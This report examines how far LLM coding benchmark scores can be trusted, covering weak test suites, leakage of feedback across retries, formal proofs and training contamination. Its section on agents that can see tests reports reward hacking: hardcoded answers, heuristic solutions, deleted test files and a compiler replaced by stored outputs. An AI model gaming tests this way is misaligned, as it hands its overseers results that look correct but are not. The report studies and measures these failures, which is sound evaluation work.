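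The 7.7% for CodeContests doesn't contradict the 4% in AlphaCode's audit, because the 7.7% is a share of wrong programs and the 4% is a share of accepted programs. The two figures also come from different problems and programs.

AutoCode, the method behind the last row, uses a language model to write three kinds of program. A validator rejects inputs that break the problem's rules. The model writes three validators, and AutoCode keeps the one that best separates valid from invalid inputs in a trial set of 40, 30 of which are almost valid. A generator produces tests, and a checker decides whether an output is acceptable, since some problems have several right answers.

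The generator produces every possible small input, large random or extreme inputs, and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run slowly. For the largest-sum problem, the small inputs might be all 155 lists of one to three whole numbers between −2 and 2. Fourteen of these contain only negative numbers and would expose the first faulty program. Lists of 100,000 numbers would expose the slow one.

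On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with submissions written by language models, AutoCode's verdicts matched the official ones 98.7% of the time, with a at 1.3% and b at 1.2%. The improvement over the larger experiment may have come from using GPT-5 to write the tests instead of OpenAI's older o3, or from the change in problems and submissions.

Slow programs are also hard for language models to expose. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang et al., 2025) tested 19 models by showing them wrong Codeforces programs and asking for one input that would make each program fail. The best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time overall but only 21.2% of the time on programs that had exceeded the time limit. Two experienced human contestants, working on a sample of 20 problems, succeeded 93.3% of the time. When the task was to write 20 tests for a problem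 without seeing any particular program, the same model's tests exposed 95.7% of the wrong programs, compared with 97.2% for the humans' tests. Newer models may do better.

### Tests written by experts

*AetherCode* used experts to add to and check its automatically generated tests. It collected more than 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. It recruited 67 competitive programmers to write further tests aimed at the incorrect solutions, and a smaller group of contest medalists with experience in setting problems then reviewed every suite.

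The finished tests accept all of the collected correct solutions and reject all of the incorrect ones. But a and b may still be above zero for new programs, because the experts wrote tests specifically to defeat those incorrect solutions. Even if a problem's tests rejected every program in a fresh random sample of 20 wrong ones, the true value of a for that problem could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

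Tests can also come from contest organizers. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses official tests for 232 problems from China's national olympiad and from university contests. The researchers checked the tests against correct submissions and left out problems that need a special program to judge the output. These two steps remove the two main sources of false negatives in CodeContests.

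Wang and colleagues then scored the models with increasing numbers of tests, and every model's score fell, including those of strong reasoning models such as o4-mini. Extra tests can never raise a score, but they can leave it unchanged, so the drop shows that the smaller suites had accepted wrong or slow programs. OJBench averages about 32 tests per problem and CodeContests about 204, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality.

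### Do the platforms' own tests miss mistakes?

Submitting to the platform avoids the gaps in copied tests, but a platform's own tests also let some wrong programs through. On Codeforces, contestants can earn points by "hacking" a rival's program, which means finding a valid input that breaks it after it has passed the contest's tests. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, collected 288,617 of these inputs, covering 5,578 problems. (They call a wrong program that passes a false negative, the reverse of the usage here.)

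Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and most of the others made it run out of time. The collection shows that such mistakes are common, but it can't be used to calculate a, because it doesn't include the number of wrong programs that the tests caught. It also overstates the gaps in the final tests. In an ordinary contest, Codeforces runs preliminary tests first and a fuller set at the end, so some of the hacked programs would have failed the final tests anyway.

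Hort and Moonen cite *Who Judges the Judge*, an audit of the Japanese contest site AtCoder. The audit ran 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems on additional random tests and found at least one wrong program for 43.1% of the problems. Each problem had nearly 600 accepted programs on average, and a single wrong one was enough for the problem to count. A published subset of the data contains 3,043 wrong programs, about 0.6% of all the accepted ones. The full number is higher, and random tests miss some faults, but the share of accepted programs known to be wrong is far smaller than 43.1%.

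Evidence about LeetCode itself is scarce, and no published audit appears to give a value of *a* for its tests. Outsiders can't inspect its hidden tests, but they could submit programs with known faults and count how many of them LeetCode accepts.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in the experiment by Rua and colleagues is indirect evidence that LeetCode's tests rarely reject correct programs (false negatives). The model could hardly have done so well if the tests rejected even 2% of correct programs for those 99 problems. But the score doesn't show how many wrong programs the same tests would accept.

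### What a formal proof would add

Formal verification can cover every permitted input at once. As *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, it requires the program, a specification in precise logical terms, and a proof that the program meets it. Software such as Lean or Verus then checks the proof.

For the largest-sum problem, the specification could consist of two statements about every permitted list:

1. The output is the sum of one or more consecutive numbers in the list.
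2. No other choice of consecutive numbers has a larger sum.

The first faulty program returns 0 for [−3], which violates statement 1, so no valid proof can exist for it. The slow program satisfies both statements, since neither limits running time. Checking time and memory limits requires a separate proof or an ordinary test.

*Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025) turned 4,715 problems from APPS into Lean exercises in which a model must write the program and then prove several theorems about it. On about 100 randomly chosen problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 30% of the 406 theorems and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 18%. Some of the theorems were trivial, such as the statement that a number whose type rules out negative values is at least zero. The task is hard for people too. One person spent ten hours on a single problem and wrote the program but completed none of the proofs.

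Later systems do much better, but their results depend heavily on what they are asked to produce. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 722 LeetCode and 284 Codeforces problems in Rust. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that passed all the tests for 97.5% of the problems. Given a correct program and its specification, it proved the program correct in only 13.8% of cases. For 6.8% of the problems, it produced an acceptable program, specification and proof.

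Feedback from the proof checker helped a great deal. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 found a valid proof for 20.5% within ten independent attempts and for 48.5% within ten rounds of repair. The repair runs may have included one more attempt, but one attempt can't account for a gap of 28 points. The advantage over resampling was much smaller in the experiments with test results. A likely reason is that a failed test shows only that the output was wrong, while a proof checker reports which step it could not verify.

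By October 2026, a more elaborate system had settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, an established program-verification benchmark, by proving or disproving the given statement in each. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, an agent built on Anthropic's Fable-5 model that could divide a proof among many copies of itself.

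The researchers then gave the agent 2,000 statements about Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, all of which had passed a set of reference tests. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, the agent proved 52.7% of them overall, with rates of 66.7% for easy problems and 37.6% for hard ones. Each statement describes only one property of a program, so proving it may not show that the program is fully correct.

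The agent left the other statements unresolved and disproved none. The lack of disproofs is only weak evidence that the programs are correct, because Ganguly and colleagues had already removed statements for which an automatic search found a counterexample. Many of the unresolved statements may be true but hard to prove. For example, a Rust program can crash if a number grows too large for its storage, so a proof has to rule this out at every addition, even where it could never happen.

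A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. If an experimenter accepted only proved programs, *a* would be close to zero but *b* would be very large. GPT-5.5's score on the problems of Xie and colleagues would fall from 97.5% to 6.8%, although most of the rejected programs may well be correct.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification, which may be incomplete. If the specification for the largest-sum problem left out statement 1, the first faulty program would have a valid proof, because 0 is at least as large as any sum of negative numbers. A program that always returned one billion would also have a valid proof, because that is the largest sum any permitted list can have.

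Real benchmarks contain similar gaps. In one of Dougherty and Mehta's exercises, a program must find the lowest cost of winning an election in which each voter either takes a payment or joins once enough others have. The solution must satisfy four theorems: the cost is at least zero, it is no more than the sum of all the payments, it is zero if no voter needs persuading, and it is zero in one particular example. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all four. Dougherty and Mehta acknowledge that their theorems may not cover everything a solution should do.

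In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked CLEVER, a benchmark that restates 161 HumanEval problems in Lean. They found apparent errors in the reference specifications of 80 problems, and the benchmark's creators accepted all the findings. On the problems without such errors, the best of the three AI agents tested produced a verified solution 96.2% of the time. For these fairly simple problems, writing the right specification had become a bigger obstacle than proving that a program meets it.

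Tests can help find errors in specifications. Xie and colleagues ran their specifications on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that accepted at least one. The specification for LeetCode's problem 34, which asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted the impossible positions −9 and −8. The team corrected these specifications, but this method, like any testing, finds only the gaps that the chosen outputs reveal.

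A proof also assumes that the software running the program works correctly. *FVSpec* (2026) cites a case in which automated testing of a compression library verified in Lean found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that executes Lean programs. The library's proof did not cover the runtime.

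## When the tests that give feedback also give the score

A model writes its first program without having seen any of the hidden tests. If that program fails and the judge returns the failing input with the expected output, the model knows one of the tests when it writes its next program. The judge then scores the new program on the same suite, so the final score no longer comes only from unseen tests.

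In Zhang and Kothari's LeetCode experiment, each wrong answer revealed one test and a timeout revealed none, so a model with ten attempts could use feedback from at most nine of several hundred tests. Handling the revealed tests one at a time can get a program through if it fails only two or three tests, but not if it fails dozens for unrelated reasons.

Each retry also gives the model another chance to produce a wrong program that passes the tests, even under blind resampling, where the model sees no failing input.

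### Three responses to a failing case

Suppose the judge reports that the two-round program for *Add Digits* returned 10 for 199 when the expected output was 1. The model could recognize that the mistake was fixing the number of rounds in advance, and write a loop that runs until one digit remains. It could change two rounds to three, just to pass the known case. Or it could add a special case that returns 1 for 199.

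The special case fixes no other input. For example, 289 also needs three rounds, and the program would still return 10. The patch happens to be correct because no permitted input needs more than three rounds, but you couldn't infer that from the revealed test. If the problem allowed longer numbers, a 1 followed by 22 nines would need four rounds.

A judge accepts both the loop and the patch. It would also accept the special case if 199 were the only test that needed three rounds.

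### The repair of "Minimum Cost to Equalize Array"

Zhang and Kothari's main example of a successful repair is harder to classify. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the problem on its third attempt, after passing 98.3% of the tests on the first and 99.1% on the second.

In LeetCode's *minimum cost to equalize array*, adding 1 to a single number in a list costs cost1, and adding 1 to two different numbers at once costs cost2. The task is to make all the numbers equal at the lowest total cost. When cost2 is low, raising every number above the list's original maximum can reduce the total, because the extra additions to the other numbers can be paired with additions to the smallest. The program therefore has to choose the value that all the numbers will reach.

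For a given target, the cost is easy to calculate. Let G be the total number of steps needed and g the number needed by the smallest element. The solution published as walkccc.me's *3139. Minimum Cost to Equalize Array* uses

P = min(⌊G/2⌋, G − g)

cost = cost1 × (G − 2P) + cost2 × P

where P is the number of paired steps and ⌊G/2⌋ is half of G, rounded down. That solution tries every target from the largest number up to almost twice that number. The programs by o4-mini tried only a few targets: the largest number, called base, the next integer, and some values around a threshold, T0. The printed code fragments don't define T0, but both wrong answers fit one definition: the lowest target at which the smallest element needs no more steps than all the others combined.

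| Attempt | Targets tried | Failing input | Program's answer | Correct answer | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | base, base + 1, T0, T0 + 1 | [55, 52, 29, 11], costs 18 and 2 | 122 | 118 | T0 − 1 |
| 2 | base, base + 1, T0 − 1, T0 | [60, 19, 53, 31, 57], costs 60 and 2 | 144 | 90 | T0 + 1 |
| 3 | base, base + 1, T0 − 1, T0, T0 + 1 | None | Accepted | – | – |

For the first failing input, T0 is 63. Reaching 63 takes 52 paired steps and one single step, which cost 104 + 18 = 122, while reaching 62 takes 50 paired steps and one single step, which cost 118. For the second failing input, T0 is 61. Reaching 61 takes 42 paired steps and one single step, which cost 144, while reaching 62 takes 45 paired steps and no single step, which cost 90.

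On these inputs, the first revision added the target T0 − 1 but dropped T0 + 1, although Zhang and Kothari describe both revisions as widening the search. The second failing input needs T0 + 1, so the first program would have answered it correctly. The model had fixed one case and broken another, while the share of tests passed went up.

This looks like patching, since the model put in a missing value after each failure and stopped when the failures stopped. The only justification that Zhang and Kothari report for the final list is that it passed. But there is also an argument for it. Take a list of n numbers, with n at least 3 and cost2 less than twice cost1. (Otherwise the cheapest method is to raise everything to base in single steps.)

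1. Below T0, the smallest element needs more steps than all the others combined. Raising the target by 1 always changes the cost by the same amount, (n − 1) × cost2 − (n − 2) × cost1. The cost therefore follows a straight line, and its lowest point is at one end, either base or T0 − 1.
2. From T0 upward, all the steps can be paired, except for one left over when G is odd. Raising the target by 2 adds 2n steps and leaves G odd or even as before, so it only adds cost. The best target is one of the first two available, which are T0 and T0 + 1, or base and base + 1 if base is higher than T0.

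Together these cases give exactly the five targets in the third program, so the list is sufficient, whether or not the model derived it this way. The rest of the program must also be right. For example, it must ignore targets below base and treat expensive paired steps separately, and the printed fragments don't show whether it does.

Someone without a proof could compare the program with an exhaustive one on small inputs. Lists of up to five numbers from 1 to 6, combined with two whole-number costs from 1 to 4, give about 150,000 inputs. The first program fails on one of these, [1, 6, 6, 6] with costs of 2 and 1, and the second fails on another, [1, 3, 3, 3, 3] with costs of 4 and 1. Agreement on all 150,000 would be good evidence that the third program is correct, and it would not depend on LeetCode's tests.

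Such a check is worthwhile because plausible solutions to this problem are often wrong. In *June 2024 Archives* (2024), a programmer describes taking several days to find an algorithm for a version of the problem in a weekly coding challenge. None of the other Perl and Raku solutions the programmer found gave the same results.

### How false positives accumulate

If each wrong program has an independent 4% chance of passing the tests, a model that cannot solve a problem has a 33.5% chance of passing it within ten attempts.

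Real attempts are not independent. If the model submits the same wrong program every time, the chance of a false positive stays at 4% however many attempts it gets. Uneven tests have a similar effect. Suppose the tests accept 40% of wrong programs on one problem in ten and none on the other nine. The average is still 4%, but ten attempts now produce a false positive on only 9.9% of problems.

Feedback can instead raise the chance of a false positive, because each message helps the model remove a failure that the tests would have caught. If the chance of passing rose by one point per attempt, from 4% on the first to 13% on the tenth, the model would pass an unsolvable problem within ten attempts 59% of the time. No experiment described here measures this rise, so 33.5% is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a run with feedback.

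On a whole benchmark, false positives make up a growing share of the accepted programs. The earlier example had 100 problems, of which the model solved 60 with a chance of 0.9 per attempt, 25 with a chance of 0.3, and 15 never. If the tests accept 4% of wrong programs and reject no correct ones, the average results without feedback are:

| Attempts allowed | Problems accepted | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Wrong share of accepted |
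|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 5 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 4.9 | 6% |
| 10 | 89.6 | 82.2 | 7.4 | 8% |

About two-thirds of the programs accepted on the tenth attempt itself are wrong. False positives also prevent the model from reaching some correct solutions, because the procedure ends when a wrong program passes. With perfect tests, the model would have solved 84.3 problems within ten attempts instead of 82.2.

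The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with more tries only because the problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that for any single problem, if the tries are independent, the expected share of accepted answers that are correct is the same for any number of tries. But the model solves the easy problems early, so later acceptances come mostly from problems on which its programs are usually wrong.

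Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, accepted those that passed the benchmark's original tests, and checked the accepted ones with the much larger test suite of HumanEval+. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models. They also calculated that a user who loses four times as much from a wrong program as they gain from a correct one should make five or fewer attempts with any of the four models compared. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics, where human checkers found more false positives among answers that had taken more attempts to pass.

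These experiments used blind resampling, so no model had seen a test. They show that hiding the tests from the model would not stop false positives from accumulating.

### Agents that can see some of the tests

Held-out tests, which the experimenter uses only for scoring, can show whether a program that passes the visible tests also passes others. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used them in *EvilGenie* to study reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task. They gave each of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to three coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run code. The agents could see and run most of the tests, but they weren't told that the researchers had held out a random 30%, up to ten per problem.

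The tests for nine of the problems rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table gives the results for the other 145, and its last row covers hardcoding on those nine. A heuristic solution works for many inputs but doesn't solve the problem in general, such as a program that solves small cases properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones.

| Final program | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
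|---|---|---|---|
| General and correct | 112 (77%) | 61 (42%) | 85 (59%) |
| General but incorrect | 31 (21%) | 51 (35%) | 54 (37%) |
| Heuristic | 1 (1%) | 30 (21%) | 0 |
| Hardcoded answers | 1 (1%) | 3 (2%) | 0 |
| Agent changed or deleted test files | 0 | 0 | 6 (4%) |
| Hardcoded answers, faulty problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Hardcoding was rare on problems with sound tests but common on the nine with faulty tests. In one of these nine, the program must find a pair of numbers with a certain property. For the input 1, any positive whole number paired with 1 is a valid answer, but the tests accept only 20250126 paired with 1. A general program would produce that number only by luck. The exact rates are very uncertain with only nine faulty problems, but all three agents hardcoded answers far more often on them.

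Gemini CLI changed or deleted test files in six cases. All six programs were still correct, and Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to a habit of cleaning up files.

Held-out tests can miss many heuristic solutions. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions, 24 failed the visible tests, so they would not have scored anyway. Of the six that passed, three failed a held-out test and three passed every test. Gabor and colleagues blame the tests' poor coverage of possible inputs, and splitting the tests at random leaves the same gaps in both halves.

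Four general programs also failed the held-out tests because they were too slow or missed an edge case. These are false alarms if the tests are used to detect reward hacking, but the programs were still wrong, so they count as real failures when measuring correctness.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters tests to contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by exploiting them. Frontier models often did, and stronger models generally did so more often. Gabor and colleagues ran ten models in a common setup and found no such overall pattern, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate of hacking fell as capability rose. They caution that the hacking may have shifted to harder tasks than the ones they tested.

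*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. In 30 large tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel, the visible tests check features one at a time and the held-out tests combine them. Agents came close to a perfect visible score in most settings, but their held-out scores varied widely.

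In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. A later version consisted of stored outputs for the visible tests and scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the later version because it chose versions by their visible-test scores, as a retry procedure keeps whichever program the judge accepts.

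A gap can arise without an agent gaming the tests. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. The gaps also grew with program size, so they are probably much smaller for interview problems. *EvilGenie* split the tests randomly, and Claude Code passed all the visible tests on 70 of the 145 sound problems. On 64 of those 70, it also passed all the held-out tests, a difference of four percentage points. For the other two agents, the difference was about one point.

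### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give feedback only from the sample tests and submit the final program to the judge once. The model then sees none of the hidden tests and works with the same examples as a person reading the problem. However, it also gets less information about its mistakes. The faulty *Add Digits* program passes both sample tests, so the model would get no message. LeetCode's first two examples for the array problem would not have exposed either of o4-mini's mistakes, because the best target in both is the largest number. *RefineRL* (2026), a method for training models on contest problems, is meant to compensate by having the model keep looking for faults after the sample tests pass.

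Another option is to return the verdict without the failing input. Many contest judges do this, so it is realistic, and the model can't copy an expected answer it has never seen. The loss of information may be small. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication of an earlier comparison, found that test results led to the most repairs overall, but simple feedback stayed competitive and did slightly better on HumanEval.

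Hiding the inputs doesn't reliably prevent narrow patches, however. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had models repair bugs in real Python projects, using visible tests that a model had written. They scored the results with hidden tests from the projects' developers:

| Repairs that came to pass the visible tests | Total | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests |
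|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tests shown | 22 | 8 | 14 (64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pass or fail only | 14 | 6 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o, tests shown | 22 | 9 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o, pass or fail only | 16 | 5 | 11 (69%) |

With only a pass or fail signal, both models produced fewer correct repairs, and the share that failed the hidden tests stayed high. The numbers are small, and faults in the model-written tests may have caused some failures. The repairs also began with programs that had already failed, which were probably the harder cases. Among Claude's programs that passed the visible tests without repair, only 22% failed the hidden ones.

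Holding out some tests lets the model get full feedback on the others and still be scored on tests it hasn't seen. The experimenter needs either a suite that can be divided, which LeetCode's judge doesn't offer, or a separate set of tests for feedback. The model could then debug against the separate set and submit to LeetCode once at the end. Dividing a suite leaves fewer tests for both feedback and scoring. If only one test exposes a certain mistake, a randomly held-out 30% of the suite will include that test 30% of the time. If five tests expose the mistake, the held-out part will include at least one of them about 83% of the time.

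Adding visible tests is a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

Code review can catch programs that tests miss. Gabor and colleagues asked several language models to label the agents' programs as legitimate, heuristic or hacked. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases, though there were only 12. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 flagged programs by hand but only spot-checked the others, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

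Review requires human time or extra model calls, and it replaces a fixed rule with a judgment about what counts as a heuristic. Reviewers have to look for ordinary mistakes as well as cheating. o4-mini's first two programs for the array problem were both wrong, but a reviewer searching only for hardcoded answers would have found none in their candidate lists.

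## Problems the model may have seen in training

Held-out tests can't show whether the model saw a problem in training, because they only check whether its program works on inputs it did not see during the run. *Add Digits* has been on LeetCode for years, and a model that remembers a published solution will pass every hidden test without having to solve the problem.

### What counts as contamination

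Contamination means that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. Several kinds of training text could help a model with *Add Digits*, but not all of them count:

| Text in the training data | Example for *Add Digits* | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the problem | LeetCode's statement, pasted into a blog post | Yes |
| Published solution | A GitHub file that returns 0 for 0 and 1 + (n − 1) mod 9 for any other n | Yes, even without the statement |
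| Reworded version | A page on another site that asks for a number's "digital root" | Yes |
| Common technique | Code that splits a number into digits to check for a palindrome | No |

A practical test for borderline cases is whether the memorized solution would pass the new problem's tests with only the names changed. A digital-root program would pass, but the palindrome code would not. Having seen that code in training still makes the new problem easier for the model, just as practice helps a human candidate.

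*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider definition of contamination that includes training examples merely similar to the test problem. It also distinguishes contamination from memorization, where the model can reproduce its training data almost exactly.

A model can train on a solution without being able to reproduce it. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) gave two models 315 Codeforces problems that were public before either model's training cutoff. They ran each program on at most three sample tests, which is lenient. When told to plan before coding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 28.6% of the hard problems, and GPT-4o solved 9.5%. Jha and Jha say their scores measure retrieval and reasoning combined.

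Public interview problems are especially likely to appear in training data. LeetCode keeps the same problems online for years, and people preparing for interviews post their solutions. On Codeforces, anyone can read the competitors' programs after a contest. Some model developers also train on such problems deliberately, and Jain and colleagues name the open model StarCoder2 as an example. The prompt may make a model more likely to reproduce a memorized solution, because experimenters usually paste in the statement and starter code exactly as they appear online, including function names such as `addDigits`.

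Developers can try to filter test problems out of the training data, but text matching misses copies with small changes. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, contains a marker so that developers can exclude it, but Roberts and colleagues point out that BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data. Filters are even less likely to catch a solution posted on GitHub without its problem statement.

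### How much contamination can add

Suppose a model has seen 40% of the problems in training and solves 95% of those, but solves only 60% of the unseen ones. Its score is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 38% + 36% = 74%

Suppose a model saw 40% of the problems in training, and it solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall score is 74%, which is 14 points above its rate on unseen problems. Contamination accounts for all 14 points only if the model would otherwise have solved 60% of the seen problems too. If those problems are easier, and it would have solved 80% of them anyway, contamination added only 0.4 × 15 = 6 points, and the other 8 come from the easier problems. The score is 74% in both cases, so we can't tell from the score which is true.

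The number of copies of a problem in the training data also matters. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which researchers trained one model with test questions inserted a known number of times, and an otherwise identical model without them. A single copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, so the effect on programming problems could be larger or smaller. But a famous interview problem may have hundreds of copies online, while one from last week's contest has very few.

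### Comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Most studies instead compare its pass rates on problems published before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the older problems, the researchers attribute the difference to contamination. This inference has three premises:

1. The older and newer problems are equally hard.
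2. The cutoff date is known, and no later material entered the training data.
3. Both groups contain enough problems to rule out chance.

The most doubtful assumption is that the older and newer problems are equally hard, since LeetCode's difficulty labels may not mean the same thing from year to year. Zhang and Stadie prove that without this assumption, one model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff cannot determine how much contamination raised its pass rate on the older ones. The increase could be anything from zero to that entire pass rate. Equal pass rates don't prove that a model is uncontaminated either, since easier new problems could hide the effect.

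Zhang and Stadie also asked five models to forecast events that were all decided after the models' cutoffs, so contamination was impossible. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier events, probably because knowledge of current affairs goes out of date. Knowledge of algorithms goes out of date more slowly, so this problem should matter less for programming.

Training cutoff dates are often vague. Some developers give a month, others only a year, and OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. If some of the "new" problems were in the training data, the gap between scores on old and new problems shrinks, and the comparison understates contamination.

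The number of problems limits how precisely contamination can be measured. *BACE* (2026), a method for generating code and tests together, used 80 problems from after March 2025 so that they would be newer than its models' training cutoffs. With 80 problems on each side of a cutoff and pass rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in pass rates is about ±15 points, so contamination that raised the pass rate by 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

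### GitHub copies of Codeforces and Project Euler problems

Roberts and colleagues made the comparison depend less on the problems being equally difficult. They collected problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. They gave these to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which both had a training cutoff of September 2021, and counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem. If the models had learned from those repositories, they should do better on problems that were mentioned more often, but only on those from before the cutoff.

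For Codeforces, the researchers used a regression to predict the share of tests a program passed from the problem's difficulty rating and the logarithm of its GitHub mentions. For Project Euler, they asked for the answer directly, without a program. The table shows how much the odds of success rose with each unit of the logarithm:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | +4.5% | 0.0% |
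| GPT-3.5, Codeforces | +2.5% | +1.4% (not significant) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | +47.8% | No problem solved |
| GPT-3.5, Project Euler | +27.7% (not significant) | No problem solved |

If the logarithm is natural, a hundredfold increase in mentions would raise a GPT-4 success rate of 50% to about 55% on Codeforces and 86% on Project Euler. The larger effect on Project Euler makes sense because its answers are single numbers, which are easier to memorize than programs.

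Harder new problems would lower the scores after the cutoff, but they wouldn't obviously remove the link between scores and GitHub mentions. The disappearance of that link on Codeforces is therefore better evidence of contamination than a drop in scores alone. On Project Euler, the models solved none of the newer problems, so no link could be measured, and very hard problems would have produced the same result.

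The Codeforces evidence has weaknesses too. The regression treats each test as a separate trial, although one program's tests tend to pass or fail together, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones. The newer problems also had less than two years to spread on GitHub. If the models had memorized widely copied problems, one might expect them to recall those problems' titles better, but they did not. Roberts and colleagues caution that some unmeasured factor could affect both exposure and performance.

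### LeetCode scores by release date

Jain and colleagues' LiveCodeBench records each problem's contest date so that experimenters can pick problems from after a model's training cutoff. Its 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, including 235 from LeetCode and 267 from AtCoder.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. The version trained to follow instructions also dropped sharply on problems published after August, just before its release. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable over the same period. With only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, a monthly score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±23 points, but a fall from 60% to almost zero is too large to be chance.

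Contamination is the best explanation for DeepSeek's drop on newer LeetCode problems, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall. Jain and colleagues made the tests for some of the more recent problems stricter by adding failing tests from LeetCode's judge, which could explain why DeepSeek's scores fell on LeetCode but not on AtCoder. But stricter tests or much harder problems would have lowered the other models' scores too.

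The evidence that models saw the problems in training is less clear for two other models. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores dropped on problems from November 2023 onward, around its training cutoff. Codestral's score fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones, but harder problems could explain a decline that small.

The stable AtCoder scores suggest that a model's training data can include problems from one site but few from another. Finding no sign of contamination on AtCoder therefore doesn't rule it out for the same model's LeetCode score.

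Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and two older models, Codex and CodeGen, on LeetCode problems from 2016–2020 and from 2022. GPT-3.5's pass rate on medium problems fell from 80% on the earlier set to 18% on the later one. Codex's fell from 17% to 3% on medium problems and from 33% to 10% on easy ones, and CodeGen's fell from 7% to 2% on easy problems.

All three models did worse on the newer problems, which may be harder. Codex and CodeGen could also have seen the older problems in training and not the newer ones, which would produce the same gap in their scores. A useful control is a model that had the same chance to see both sets.

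In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o solved 63% of 1,191 LeetCode problems. Among medium and hard problems, it tended to fail more often on those with higher numbers, which LeetCode added later. They attribute this to memorization.

If LeetCode's problems were slowly getting harder, that would also produce a gradual decline. Jo and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty label, but this can't detect a change in difficulty within a label. LeetCode publishes how many human submissions pass for each problem. A comparison with those figures would show whether people also struggle more with the newer problems, though imperfectly, because some people submit copied solutions.

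Jo and colleagues also took 750 problems that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one to three keywords in each with synonyms. The model still solved 694 of them (93%) with one word replaced and 680 (91%) with three replaced. They conclude that the model depends on familiar wording, but they don't report a second run with the original wording. GPT-4o would probably have failed some of these problems on any second try, because they were chosen for its success on the first. Zhang and Kothari's 32 hard problems have the same selection problem in the opposite direction. Even if rewording caused every new failure, at least nine in ten solutions didn't depend on the exact words.

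### Using newer models to measure difficulty

Zhang and Stadie used models with later training cutoffs as the control that the LeetCode studies lacked. These models could have seen problems from before and after the tested model's cutoff, so a fall in their scores reflects harder problems. Suppose the tested model's score falls from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, while the controls' scores fall from 80% to 74%. Subtracting the controls' 6-point fall from the tested model's 15-point fall leaves 9 points that harder problems don't explain.

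They applied this method to LiveCodeBench problems published within 160 days of each model's cutoff. The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also adjust for the problems' difficulty labels:

| Model | Training cutoff | Unexplained drop, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 8.9 | 1.5 to 16.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 7.9 | −0.2 to 15.6 |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
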